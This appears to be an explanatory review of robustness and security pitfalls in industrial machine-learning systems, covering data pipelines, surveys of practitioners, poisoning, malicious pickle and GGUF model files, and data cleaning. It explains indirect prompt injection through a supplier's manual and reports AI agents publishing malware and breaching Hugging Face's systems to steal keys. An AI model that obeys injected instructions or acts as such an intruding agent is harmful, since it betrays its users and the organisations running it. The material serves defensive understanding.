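# Robustness and security pitfalls in machine-learning systems, as industry practitioners report them

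## What are robustness and security pitfalls, and how do we learn of them?

In machine learning (ML), a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to flag fraud and hospitals use it to read scans. An ML system consists of one or more learned models and the data pipelines, software, hardware and people that put them to use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that the learned part is commonly a small share of the whole system. Much of the operational risk is outside the learned part, in data dependencies, configuration, connecting code and the applications that use the predictions.

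A pitfall is a recurring mistake or weak point in building or running a machine-learning (ML) system that leads to failure or exposes the system to attack. The academic paper *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identified ten "subtle pitfalls" in research that applies ML to security problems. These flaws can make a system look better on paper than it is, and in industry people then rely on the system. Practitioners are the people who build, test, run, secure or oversee ML systems as part of their work, and much of what outsiders know about pitfalls in industry comes from asking them.

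### The life of an ML system

Suppose a water company wants to know which of its pumps will fail within two weeks. Engineers fit the pumps with vibration and temperature sensors, gather two years of readings, mark the ones that preceded a breakdown, and train a model to recognise them. Every night the model scores each pump, and in the morning a planner sends out repair crews. This system's lifecycle consists of data supply, cleaning and labelling, training, testing, deployment, monitoring and retraining. Papers divide the lifecycle differently. *Landseer* (2026), a paper on defences for ML models, has four stages and stops at deployment, while *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a European survey, adds monitoring after deployment. The longer version is more useful here because many failures begin once the model is live.

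Errors can enter at every stage. A contractor might supply half of the pump readings without recording which sensors it used. The company then lacks provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what has happened to it since. The company might also start from a pre-trained model, one that somebody else trained and that others reuse or adapt, and inherit the supplier's mistakes. During labelling, a clerk might enter planned replacements as breakdowns, and the model would then learn to predict failures in healthy pumps.

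Testing has its own trap. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process and inflates the test scores. If the engineers shuffle all the readings and split them at random, neighbouring minutes from the same dying pump land on both sides of the split. The model can score well by recognising that pump, which tells the company little about pumps it has never seen. (Security staff use "data leakage" for the theft of confidential data, a different matter.)

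Once a model goes live, it can suffer from training-serving skew, a mismatch between how people prepare data for training and how the live system prepares them. For example, if the training scripts averaged vibration over an hour and the live software averages it over a minute, the unchanged model receives a different quantity under the same name. Some authors use the term more loosely, for any gap between good results in development and poor ones in use.

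The world can also change while the software stays the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Drift is a distribution shift that develops over time, for example as the pumps age. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data, such as readings from a new make of pump. In *A.I. Robustness*, a review of 380 papers, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) found researchers using "distribution shift" and "out-of-distribution data" as overlapping names for the same condition.

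Ordinary software often crashes when something goes wrong. An ML system can produce a silent failure, a wrong output that raises no error or warning. The planner at the water company still gets a tidy list every morning. Naveed and colleagues write that such a system may remain available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. They also explain that the cause is hard to find because a fault can travel between the layers of a running system, among them data preparation, the model's own computation, the servers, and the application where people use the result. The planner might see many false alarms caused by an averaging script three steps upstream that nobody has opened in a year.

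### Robustness and security

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or manipulated. To apply that definition in practice, someone has to specify which input changes count and how much performance loss is acceptable. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) calls a deployed model robust if input changes within a stated domain do not push its performance below a permitted tolerance. A model that supports clinical decisions is allowed far less loss than a spam filter.

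One simple measure that they present divides a model's accuracy on altered test data by its accuracy on the clean originals:

robustness score = accuracy on altered data ÷ accuracy on clean data

A pump model that is right 90% of the time on clean readings and 72% of the time on noisy ones scores 0.8, the ratio of noisy to clean accuracy. A second model with 80% and 72% scores 0.9, although it does no better on the noisy readings and worse on the clean ones. Testers therefore need to report the raw accuracies with the ratio. The ratio also covers only the alterations that the testers thought of.

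Security is the protection of the whole system, including its data, models and infrastructure, against people who mean to misuse or damage it. Two cases at the water company show that robustness and security can fail separately. In the first, a vibration sensor wears out over the winter and begins to read low. The readings are unlike any the model has processed before, and it rates a failing pump as healthy. Nobody attacked the system, so stronger passwords would not have prevented the error. In the second, a departing employee copies the model file and sells it to a competitor. The company's security has failed, even though the model's predictions are as sound as before and it would still pass any robustness test.

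European law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 15* is the part of the EU's AI Act on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Its paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

Many people do not separate robustness from security. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, considered treating them separately in their interviews but settled on one combined definition, because practitioners saw both as resilience under adversarial or anomalous conditions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), goes further and uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks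 on security and privacy. The two concepts do overlap. When an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, the event is both an attack and a robustness failure. Specialists speak of adversarial robustness in that case and non-adversarial robustness when the cause is, for example, a worn sensor. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) uses the same division and notes that both adversarial and non-adversarial causes can act on the model, its inputs or its training data.

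Merging the words, though, obscures the fact that the two problems need different fixes. The worn sensor is a job for a maintenance engineer, while stopping the thief requires access controls. When a survey respondent rates robustness as "highly important", a reader cannot tell which problem the respondent meant.

### The main types of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information.

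Poisoning is tampering with training data or a model so that the trained system misbehaves. A repair contractor whom the water company pays per job could add false breakdown records to the training data, so that the model predicts that healthy pumps will fail. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Anyone who adapts a pre-trained model also runs the risk that someone tampered with it before they received it.

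Evasion happens once the model is in use. The attacker alters an input so that the trained model gives a wrong output, often through a change too small for a person to notice. NIST's term for the altered input is "adversarial example". Model extraction also targets a finished model. The attacker works out details of the model's internal structure or parameters, for instance by sending it many queries, and can steal much of its value this way without access to the model file.

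Prompt injection is an attack on systems built on language models. The attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's. For example, if the water company adds an assistant that reads equipment manuals and orders spare parts, a supplier could bury a line in its manual telling the assistant to order only that supplier's brand. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a document the model reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction in as a user. Both work because the application combines untrusted text with trusted instructions in a single prompt.

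The NIST taxonomy leaves out accidental flaws, such as inaccuracy, and conventional attacks on the platforms where models run. It does not cover a stolen password to the training server, even though the theft threatens the system's security. Counts of "attacks on ML" therefore depend on whether they include conventional attacks. Research has focused mostly on attacks on models. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) collects 52 papers on security threats, of which 30 concern attacks on models, 15 attacks on data and seven attacks on the wider system.

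### How researchers gather practitioners' experience

The most common method is the semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer works from a prepared list of questions but follows up freely. Wang and colleagues, for example, interviewed 15 practitioners from 15 companies for 45 to 70 minutes each, using a protocol of 40 questions and slides that defined the key terms so that everyone talked about the same thing. Two researchers then split the transcripts into small units of meaning and labeled each by the quality under discussion (such as robustness) and by whether the speaker was describing a perception, a challenge or a solution. They grouped units that shared labels into themes, which are the study's findings.

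Coding involves judgement, so the two coders worked independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts matches expected by chance. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *e* the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*). They reached 0.76. If chance agreement were one half, they would have chosen the same label in 88% of cases. A high kappa shows that the two coders understood the transcripts alike, but not whether the interviewees described their companies correctly. Wang and colleagues also invited all 15 interviewees to check the findings, and the five who replied confirmed them.

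Questionnaires gather less detail than interviews but can reach more people. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, more than an interview team could easily manage. But the results depend on how the questions are worded. Respondents to the questionnaire in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reported whether they had "encountered a security issue related to Machine learning during a project", and how severe it was. This wording misses undetected attacks, because a person whose model was poisoned without anyone noticing will answer no.

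Many teams combine interviews and surveys. Wang and colleagues turned their interview findings into statements and asked 50 further practitioners how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average agreement was at least 3.98 for every finding. This supports the findings, but respondents can easily agree with a plausible statement about their own work, and the survey was unlikely to reveal problems that the interviews had missed.

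Case studies stay inside one organisation, so they can trace a single pitfall among everyone who deals with it. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with ten practitioners from two teams, one working on perception inside the car and the other on perception outside it. The researchers asked people to define data leakage before asking how they prevented it, which was sensible because the term is ambiguous. Because the study covers only one organisation, practitioners at another carmaker with other habits might give quite different answers.

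Finally, reviews combine the separate studies. Some also include industry reports, blogs and tool documentation, which makes them more current but also brings in vendors' claims. Such material makes up 57 of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues.

### A pooled picture up to 2022

The largest of these reviews that pool interviews and surveys is *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023). Nahar, Zhang and colleagues searched eight databases for interview and survey studies from 2010 to 2022 and ended with 50 papers: 30 based on interviews, 11 on surveys and nine on both. The papers report 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, or 4,758 in total. Seven papers gave no numbers, so the true total is higher, though some people may have taken part in more than one study.

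The team extracted 520 passages about challenges from these papers, put each on a virtual card, and sorted the cards into groups until everyone was satisfied. They then counted how many of the 50 papers mention each group.

| Area | What practitioners report | Papers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Customers and managers expect too much of ML | 17 |
| Requirements | Vague goals are hard to turn into performance measures | 17 |
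| Data | Teams struggle to check and improve data quality | 17 |
| Data | Teams lack support for detecting training-serving skew | 7 |
| Data | Teams cannot easily track data versions and provenance | 7 |
| Model development | Infrastructure and tools fall short | 19 |
| Testing | Models have no specification to test against | 19 |
| Testing | Teams neglect tests of the pipeline and the whole system | 8 |
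| Testing | No standard way exists to assess fairness, security and safety | 9 |
| Operation | Teams plan for monitoring and change only after launch | 15 |
| Process | Development is ad hoc | 11 |
| Organisation | Teams lack the mix of skills they need | 12 |

Practitioners report trouble from the first conversation with a customer to the monitoring of the finished product, and much of it has little to do with algorithms. The problems listed under testing include silent failure, where models give wrong answers rather than crash. Even the most frequent entries appear in only 19 of the 50 papers, and the low counts need careful reading. Nahar and colleagues use "training-serving skew" loosely, so the seven papers in that row include complaints about drift. Their search required words such as "software engineering" or "ML deployment" in most abstracts and had no term for attacks, so it could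 easily have missed a survey devoted to attacks. The count of nine papers for fairness, security and safety together is therefore weak evidence of how much security troubles practitioners.

The evidence also ends in 2022, before assistants built on language models became ordinary business software, and Wang and colleagues observe that reviews of this kind rest on many papers from before 2020. Some findings are out of date. For example, ten of the 50 papers report difficulty in scaling training and deployment, but several of Wang's interviewees say cloud platforms have largely taken over that work.

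### What self-reports can support

Nearly all the evidence about pitfalls in industry shares a few weaknesses, whatever the topic or sector.

Samples are seldom random, because researchers recruit whoever agrees from their own contacts, conferences, or online panels. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2025) is based on interviews with eight of the 35 practitioners approached. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 people in the EU, found mainly through professional networks and events, and acknowledge a skew towards men and large companies. Percentages from such samples describe the people interviewed and may not hold for practitioners in general. Small samples add further uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found no active measures against model theft among their 15 interviewees, but even a random sample of 15 companies would miss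 a measure that 18% of all companies take about one time in twenty.

An interview also records what a person believes and remembers. Wang and Groth had no access to their interviewees' internal systems, and they warn that the accounts may mix facts with assumptions and incomplete information. Interviews cannot reveal pitfalls that nobody noticed, which is a serious gap when the failures are silent.

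People may keep quiet about what they know. Wang and Groth expected respondents to hesitate over compliance problems, so they promised anonymity, talked informally with most of them beforehand, and used vignettes, short invented scenarios that people could react to without incriminating their employer. Studies of security incidents probably need even more care, since a company that admits a breach can lose customers or attract a regulator's attention. A low number of reported attacks may reflect few attacks, poor detection, or reluctance to disclose, and researchers can rarely tell which from a questionnaire alone.

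The last difficulty is that interviews and surveys mostly measure how often practitioners name a problem, not how often it occurs or how much harm it does. At the water company, everyone would mention messy sensor data, because they lose an hour to it every week. Perhaps nobody would mention poisoning, though one successful case could leave a district without water. Nahar and colleagues note that the papers they pooled report challenges, but typically not their relative importance or their absence, so a problem that a paper does not mention may still have been there. Practitioners' accounts are far better for establishing that a pitfall exists in real companies, how it comes about step by step, and why sensible people leave it in place.

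## What goes wrong in the supply of data and pre-trained models?

Modelling teams rarely collect their own data. At the water company, a contractor's gateway turns sensor voltages into numbers, an operations team stores them in its own database, and a data engineering team copies them to a central store every night. A data scientist opens them only after these three steps. At each handover, somebody can change the data without the next person finding out.

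Wang and Groth interviewed 14 practitioners about such handovers between April and December 2025, for about an hour each. Ten worked with data or models, in fields such as banking, retail, transport and health, and four did legal and compliance work in auditing. The researchers looked for people who handle personal data or high-risk systems, so the interviews covered data quality as a legal duty as well as an engineering one.

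Wang and Groth's 14 interviewees described a real data problem from their own work and then said what their team would realistically do in three invented situations. In the first, a deployed model performs well overall but much worse for a particular group, such as older users. In the second, management wants to quickly use an outside dataset whose documentation does not explain how or why the data were collected. In the third, a regulator asks for evidence that the training data are accurate, checked for bias and properly documented. Wang and Groth report themes and quotations but few counts, so we cannot tell from their study how common each problem was, even among the interviewees.

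### Losing track of data inside a company

The people who prepare data often do not know what the model needs. A data scientist who builds disease prediction models told Wang and Groth that upstream teams "don't always know what actually matters for the model", which makes it hard for them to write useful checks or notice that an important field is missing. At the water company, the database team might round vibration readings to whole numbers because every dashboard shows them that way. The dashboards would look the same, but the model would lose the decimals that held early signs of a worn bearing.

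Pipelines also commonly break because the owners of a source system rename, drop or retype columns, frequently without telling anyone (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*). A missing column usually stops the pipeline with an error, so somebody fixes it. A change of meaning under the same column name is more dangerous. If the contractor switches from millimetres per second to inches per second, every reading shrinks by a factor of about 25 and the model rates every pump as calm.

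One remedy is a data contract, in which the supplier and user of the data agree on columns, types and units, and software enforces the agreement. Eshun and colleagues blame the lack of enforced contracts for much of the trouble with format changes. Their paper proposes a design and takes its list of failures from earlier literature, so it does not measure how often each failure happens. A contract covers only what people write into it, and a team that does not know which fields matter will probably leave out important ones.

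To trace a failure to its source, a team needs a record of what happened to the data. Wang and Groth's interviewees called their traceability "partial at best". Individual teams kept logs, but these rarely connected the original source to the model's input. One data scientist at a bank joked that retracing a dataset's history would mean chasing down five teams and seven tools. Documentation was spread over code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis that were inconsistent with one another. One engineer's team drew diagrams of its data flows only "when something goes wrong". Versioning tools recorded that a team had added a field, but not why, or whether the company had a legal basis for using it.

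Infrastructure teams usually managed data permissions, so some people could open far more data than they needed while others waited for data they needed. Under delivery pressure, some teams gave out broad access against their own company's policy. Excess access is a security problem even if every colleague is honest, because an attacker who takes over any account that can read the data can steal them, and can also poison them if the account has write access.

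Data is hard to delete once copies have spread through a company's pipeline. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, in certain cases, that a company erase their data. Engineers can remove a customer's row from the main table, but traces remain in old training sets, intermediate extracts and derived features, which are quantities calculated from the raw records. An interviewee who works on fraud prediction said that retraining the model to remove those traces "becomes expensive or infeasible". A company that cannot follow a customer's record through its pipeline would also find it hard to recover from poisoning, because it could not follow the false records either.

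### Doubtful datasets and unclear responsibility

In response to the scenario about the undocumented dataset, several interviewees said they would resist management and block the data until someone had established its source. Others admitted that meeting the deadline sometimes takes priority. A machine-learning engineer in retail said the team might run experiments with the dataset "just to see if it helps", while knowing that it did not meet the legal standard. Another engineer called data from an untrusted source "a time bomb".

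Such an experiment can be hard to reverse. If accuracy rises by two points, those who want to keep the dataset can cite a measured gain against objectors' unmeasured concerns. People probably understate their willingness to break rules, so their admissions are more informative than their claims that they would refuse.

In the scenario where a model performs worse for one group of users, interviewees said that retraining alone would not close the gap and that they would need more data, redesigned features or a special evaluation. One data scientist wanted to fix the problem but said the business still wanted the model live, so the matter "becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision".

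Most interviewees could offer a hypothetical regulator some evidence, such as accuracy checks or a few bias tests, but many said they would struggle to document the whole path from data collection to deployment. People have to assemble some of the paperwork by hand, and one interviewee spent weeks every year on a 200-page compliance report.

No one was clearly responsible for the problem. An analyst's team believed the legal department reviewed certain procedures, while the legal department believed the analyst's team controlled them. Both wanted earlier contact. A compliance specialist said some teams treated the first legal approval as permission to do as they liked until the next major review, even though they might add new data sources in the meantime. Since the sample leans towards large companies and people with compliance experience, smaller firms with no legal department may well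 have less control over their data than these accounts suggest.

### Data cascades

Before these interviews, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues had described "data cascades" in a 2021 paper on high-stakes AI, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. In a data cascade, an early problem with the data causes further problems downstream. These compound unnoticed until the system fails, often long after people have forgotten the original decision.

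Suppose the water company's contractor mounts the sensors loosely on one make of pump, so their readings are noisy. A cleaning script discards the noisiest readings as errors. Failing pumps shake the most, so the script removes most of the evidence that this make fails. The model then gives these pumps low risk scores, and the planner sends fewer crews to inspect them. Fewer inspections mean fewer recorded faults, so the next training set makes the pumps look even safer. Each person acts reasonably on the data they have, and no step triggers an alarm.

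Tools have improved since 2021. Wang and Groth describe automated format checks, data versioning and drift tests as standard practice. These would catch a missing column, but probably not the loose sensors, whose readings had the right format from the first day. Incentives have changed less, and interviewees in 2025 still described data work as essential but invisible, rarely planned for or rewarded.

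### What developers check before they adopt a model

When a company uses a pre-trained model, a cascade can begin in another organisation. The company downloads the model, often from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models and datasets, and usually fine-tunes it by training it further on its own data. The company's developers, called downstream developers, see little of how the supplier built the model.

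For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews. They then surveyed people from an online panel, of whom 86 passed checks on their experience and attention. Finally, they sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, into the categories that had come up in the interviews. Most participants built general-purpose software, and only about a tenth worked on systems whose failure could kill people or do serious damage.

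| Concern | Average importance (1 to 5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 66 |
| Privacy breaches through the model | 4.55 | 18 |
| Content of the pre-training data | 4.52 | 4 |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 27 |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 242 |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 283 |
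| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 270 |

Developers gave some of their highest ratings to problems that hardly appear among the incidents. Their concern may still be justified, because the database draws on news coverage, and a journalist can see that a chatbot insulted a customer but not which training examples caused this. One incident could also count under several headings. Many of the 283 cases of harmful output may have begun as data problems that nobody outside the company could trace. The ratings are also so close together that their order means little.

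Developers rated checking pre-training data as important more often than they described doing it. In the survey, 96% rated checking the content of pre-training data as very or extremely important. In the interviews, only three of the 16 developers described examining a dataset's content. Five described studying information about the model, and 14 described testing the model later on. Half relied on the reputation of the company that supplied the model or data. One said that many people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

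These figures come from different groups of people, and the survey does not make up for that. Gao and colleagues limited its questions on practices to those that were common in the interviews, so they never asked the 86 respondents how often they inspect a model or its data before adopting it. Some interviewed developers may also have checked without mentioning it. But the interviewers asked specifically about choosing a model, so the small numbers probably do mean that developers neglect these checks.

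Some checks were also limited. One developer looked through a random sample of a dataset's entries. Another went further and inspected how the model was stored and the scripts that loaded it for malicious code. Developers who want to check often lack the information they need. In the survey, poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages as the highest-rated difficulty, at 4.26 out of 5.

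### How a model file can carry harmful code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. To share it, a developer saves it to a file, and the recipient's software rebuilds it in memory. The programming language Python has a built-in format for this, called pickle. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. A harmless file might call a function that arranges the weights in a table, but a malicious one can run commands on the computer, for example to steal passwords. The commands run while the file loads, so testing the model's accuracy before using it offers no protection.

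Hugging Face released Safetensors, a safer format than pickle, in September 2022. It stores the weights and a short description of them, but no executable code. Adoption has been slow. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories of model files that had at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% still contained pickle files, and the repositories that offered only pickle together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

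Hugging Face also offers a tool that converts a model to safetensors and proposes the new file to the model's owner. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) collected 43,596 of these proposals for *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. They found that use of safetensors was growing, often through such conversions, but that most developers ignored the proposals. Anyone can request conversion of any public model, so the owner may not have asked for it. Some developers also reported loading errors or worse performance after converting. Even a successful conversion often leaves the old pickle file beside the new one.

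When loading pickle files, PyTorch, the main library for building models, now permits only a short list of approved functions by default. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15%) of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that the restricted loader would reject. Some software libraries avoid these rejections by switching the restriction off. Their users then depend on scanners that search for known dangerous functions, and Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Their own tool uses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their test but also refused about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones, so engineers facing a deadline may well turn it off.

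A model download can be unsafe even when the weights are in a safe format, because the repository also contains configuration files and sometimes code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found fake models that an AI agent had published in November 2026. A configuration file pointed the loading software to the attacker's code, which ran if the user had chosen to trust code from the repository. Hugging Face gave no warning about one of the fakes, which had no weights. The platform disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

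Leaving that option off is sensible but has not always been enough. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in a widely used model-loading library that let a malicious repository run code despite the safeguard.

Language models that people run on their own computers usually come in another format, GGUF. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two sources. One source had hidden a program for remotely controlling Windows computers after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. Days later it altered the chat template, a small script in the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The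 altered template instructed the model to begin its replies with a command that would unpack the hidden program if the user ran it. The Safetensors loader rejects files with surplus data at the end, but Safetensors models also come with chat templates, so switching to that format would stop attackers from hiding a program this way but not from altering the template.

The five models had 2,428 downloads between them. Despite the article's title, this figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since one person can download a file twice and many will never have run the command. Five is a tiny share of more than three million repositories, but Düzgün, who publishes a detection tool, was looking for only one family of tricks in one format.

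Datasets can carry code as well. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on a processing machine. From there the intruder, an autonomous system of AI agents, collected passwords and keys, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it has fixed both weaknesses. Other companies that automatically import outside data could have similar weaknesses.

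### How a dataset can change after review

Some very large image datasets list web addresses with captions instead of including the images, because storing and distributing billions of pictures would be expensive and could infringe copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer looked at them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the delay. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can serve different images at the old addresses, which the dataset still pairs with the original captions. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60. The section on attacks covers whether that is enough to poison a model. The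 researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack and found none.

The countermeasure is a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a checksum for each image, and the downloading software discards any image that no longer matches its checksum. The maintainers of six datasets added checksums after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

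Checking images against their original checksums can discard a lot of usable data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original checksums. Strict enforcement would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images. Websites routinely resize and recompress images, and a checksum cannot distinguish these harmless changes from an attack. Some checksums ignore small visual changes, but an attacker can craft a harmful image that passes them.

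A checksum also proves only that a file has not changed since the checksum was recorded. Carlini and colleagues point out that Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could insert a false edit minutes before the copy is made. Editors may soon correct the live page, but the copy will keep the false text and still match its checksum. A better defence is to copy pages in random order or to hold the copy back until moderators have reviewed recent edits. Checksums have the same limitation for model files. Recording the checksum of one of the GGUF models that Düzgün found would have revealed the later change to its template, but not the hidden program, which had been in the file from the start.

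In a signed provenance record, the supplier writes down where the data or model came from, what was done to it, and a checksum of the result. The supplier signs the record with a secret digital key, and a recipient can use the matching public key to confirm that the supplier issued it and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose an impostor who uploads a fake version of a well-known company's model.

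However, a supplier can sign a false account of how it collected its data, and whoever uploaded the malicious GGUF models could have signed those too. Producing a record is also hard for companies whose staff would need to visit five teams to reconstruct it. Somebody then has to check it. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets that already came with checksums, and found that only one script per dataset verified them.

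## What goes wrong when training data are cleaned and labelled?

A dataset with a valid signature and a matching checksum can still be full of gaps, duplicates and wrong values. Somebody has to clean it before training and, for a model like the water company's, label it too. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, asked practitioners how they divided their effort among seven stages of a project. Pre-processing, which includes cleaning and labelling, took the largest share at 18%, just ahead of understanding the problem (17%) and collecting data (16%).

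From January to April 2022, 188 people in 25 countries completed the survey. Most lived in Europe or South America, because the researchers recruited through partner companies and social media. Respondents could describe up to three problems per stage in their own words. Their 244 answers on pre-processing most often concerned poor data quality, merging data from different sources and formats, and cleaning. Some also mentioned missing values or trouble understanding the data. Kalinowski and colleagues did not ask how people cleaned their data, so the answers don't show which mistakes they made.

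*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from later interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, mostly in data analysis, IT security and business roles. All 15 reported problems with data accuracy, and eight mentioned inconsistent data entry. Some described models that failed because the builder had misunderstood what the data meant. To find out what a field meant, people occasionally had to track down the staff who had collected the data.

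Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, report preliminary results from only four interviews, all with academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. Participants blamed many failures on badly formatted or inconsistently prepared inputs rather than on the model. They often checked by hand that arrays had the right dimensions at each step. One complained that tutorials use tidy practice datasets, while newly collected data are "really ugly".

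### The steps of cleaning

Cleaning often begins with removing duplicates. If a water company's gateway resends readings after a network failure, the same pump breakdown can be counted twice. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies require judgement. Two identical pumps in one station may produce almost the same readings, and a script that merges them erases one pump's history.

People make similar mistakes. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) gave invented census-style records to 51 people, most of them in technical jobs. One pair described Li Wei, a human-resources manager earning $72,000, and Wei Li, a "people operations lead" earning $71,000. The researchers had designed them as two different people, but 24 of the 51 participants merged the records. This pair was hard to judge, because the records could also describe one person whose name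 was reversed and whose job had two titles.

The next step is to fill gaps in the data, often with the average of the known values. This works reasonably well if the gaps are random, but they rarely are. If a sensor cuts out when a pump shakes violently, the gaps fall just before breakdowns, and the average puts ordinary values where the highest readings should be. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables. In 91% of them, the other columns predicted very accurately which values were missing.

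*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) describes "disguised missing values", where a placeholder such as −99 in a column of numbers stands in for missing data. If a pump has 23 hourly readings of 5 and one −99, its calculated daily average is about 0.7 instead of 5.

Converting units can introduce errors too. A script might convert every reading from inches to millimetres after one supplier has already switched to millimetres. If engineers correct the training data but not the live feed, they create training-serving skew.

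The remaining steps, filtering outliers and labelling, can do more subtle damage.

### How an outlier filter can delete the cases that matter

An outlier is a value far from the rest. Bhadauria and colleagues class outliers as signs of possible errors rather than as errors, because rare values can be correct. Automatic filters often do not make this distinction.

Suppose the water company rescales its vibration readings so that ordinary ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readings from failing bearings are rare, with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, and both groups follow a bell curve. A filter drops every reading above 3 or below −3.

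| Type of record | Before filtering | Chance of deletion | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 0.27% | about 27 | about 9,873 |
| Failing bearing | 100 | 84% | about 84 | about 16 |

The filter removes only 1.1% of the data, but three quarters of the deleted records are the ones the company most needs, and companies usually have few failure records to begin with. The 16 that remain are the mildest cases, with readings of 3 or less. In use, the model will treat a severely failing bearing as an out-of-distribution input, although the company once had dozens of examples. If the filter runs before the engineers separate the test set, the test set loses the same cases, so testing will not reveal the problem.

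Engineers usually estimate the mean and standard deviation from the mixed data. Here the 100 rare cases would push the upper cut-off to about 3.27, and the filter would still delete 77 of them. Raising the cut-off to 5 would keep 84 of them but would also keep readings of 4 from broken sensors. No threshold on this measurement can separate a broken sensor from a broken bearing, so an engineer needs other evidence, such as a second sensor or a repair record.

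Manual review does not reliably solve this. In an experiment by AbdElazim and colleagues, 31 of the 51 participants flagged at least one unusual but valid record as suspicious. The records included a female construction manager who earned $120,000. In another task, 29 flagged harmless formatting, such as an income without a dollar sign. After seeing an expert's flags, 46 participants changed an answer, and 31 of them moved towards the expert's view.

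Automatic cleaning can help or hurt a model, depending largely on how many errors the data contain. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested cleaning on materials data extracted from scientific papers. When 15% of the records were wrong, a model trained on all of them had a 32% larger prediction error than one trained on correct data, and cleaning cut that gap to about 3%. When no records were wrong, the error detector still flagged 4.5% of them, and deleting these made the model about 5% worse.

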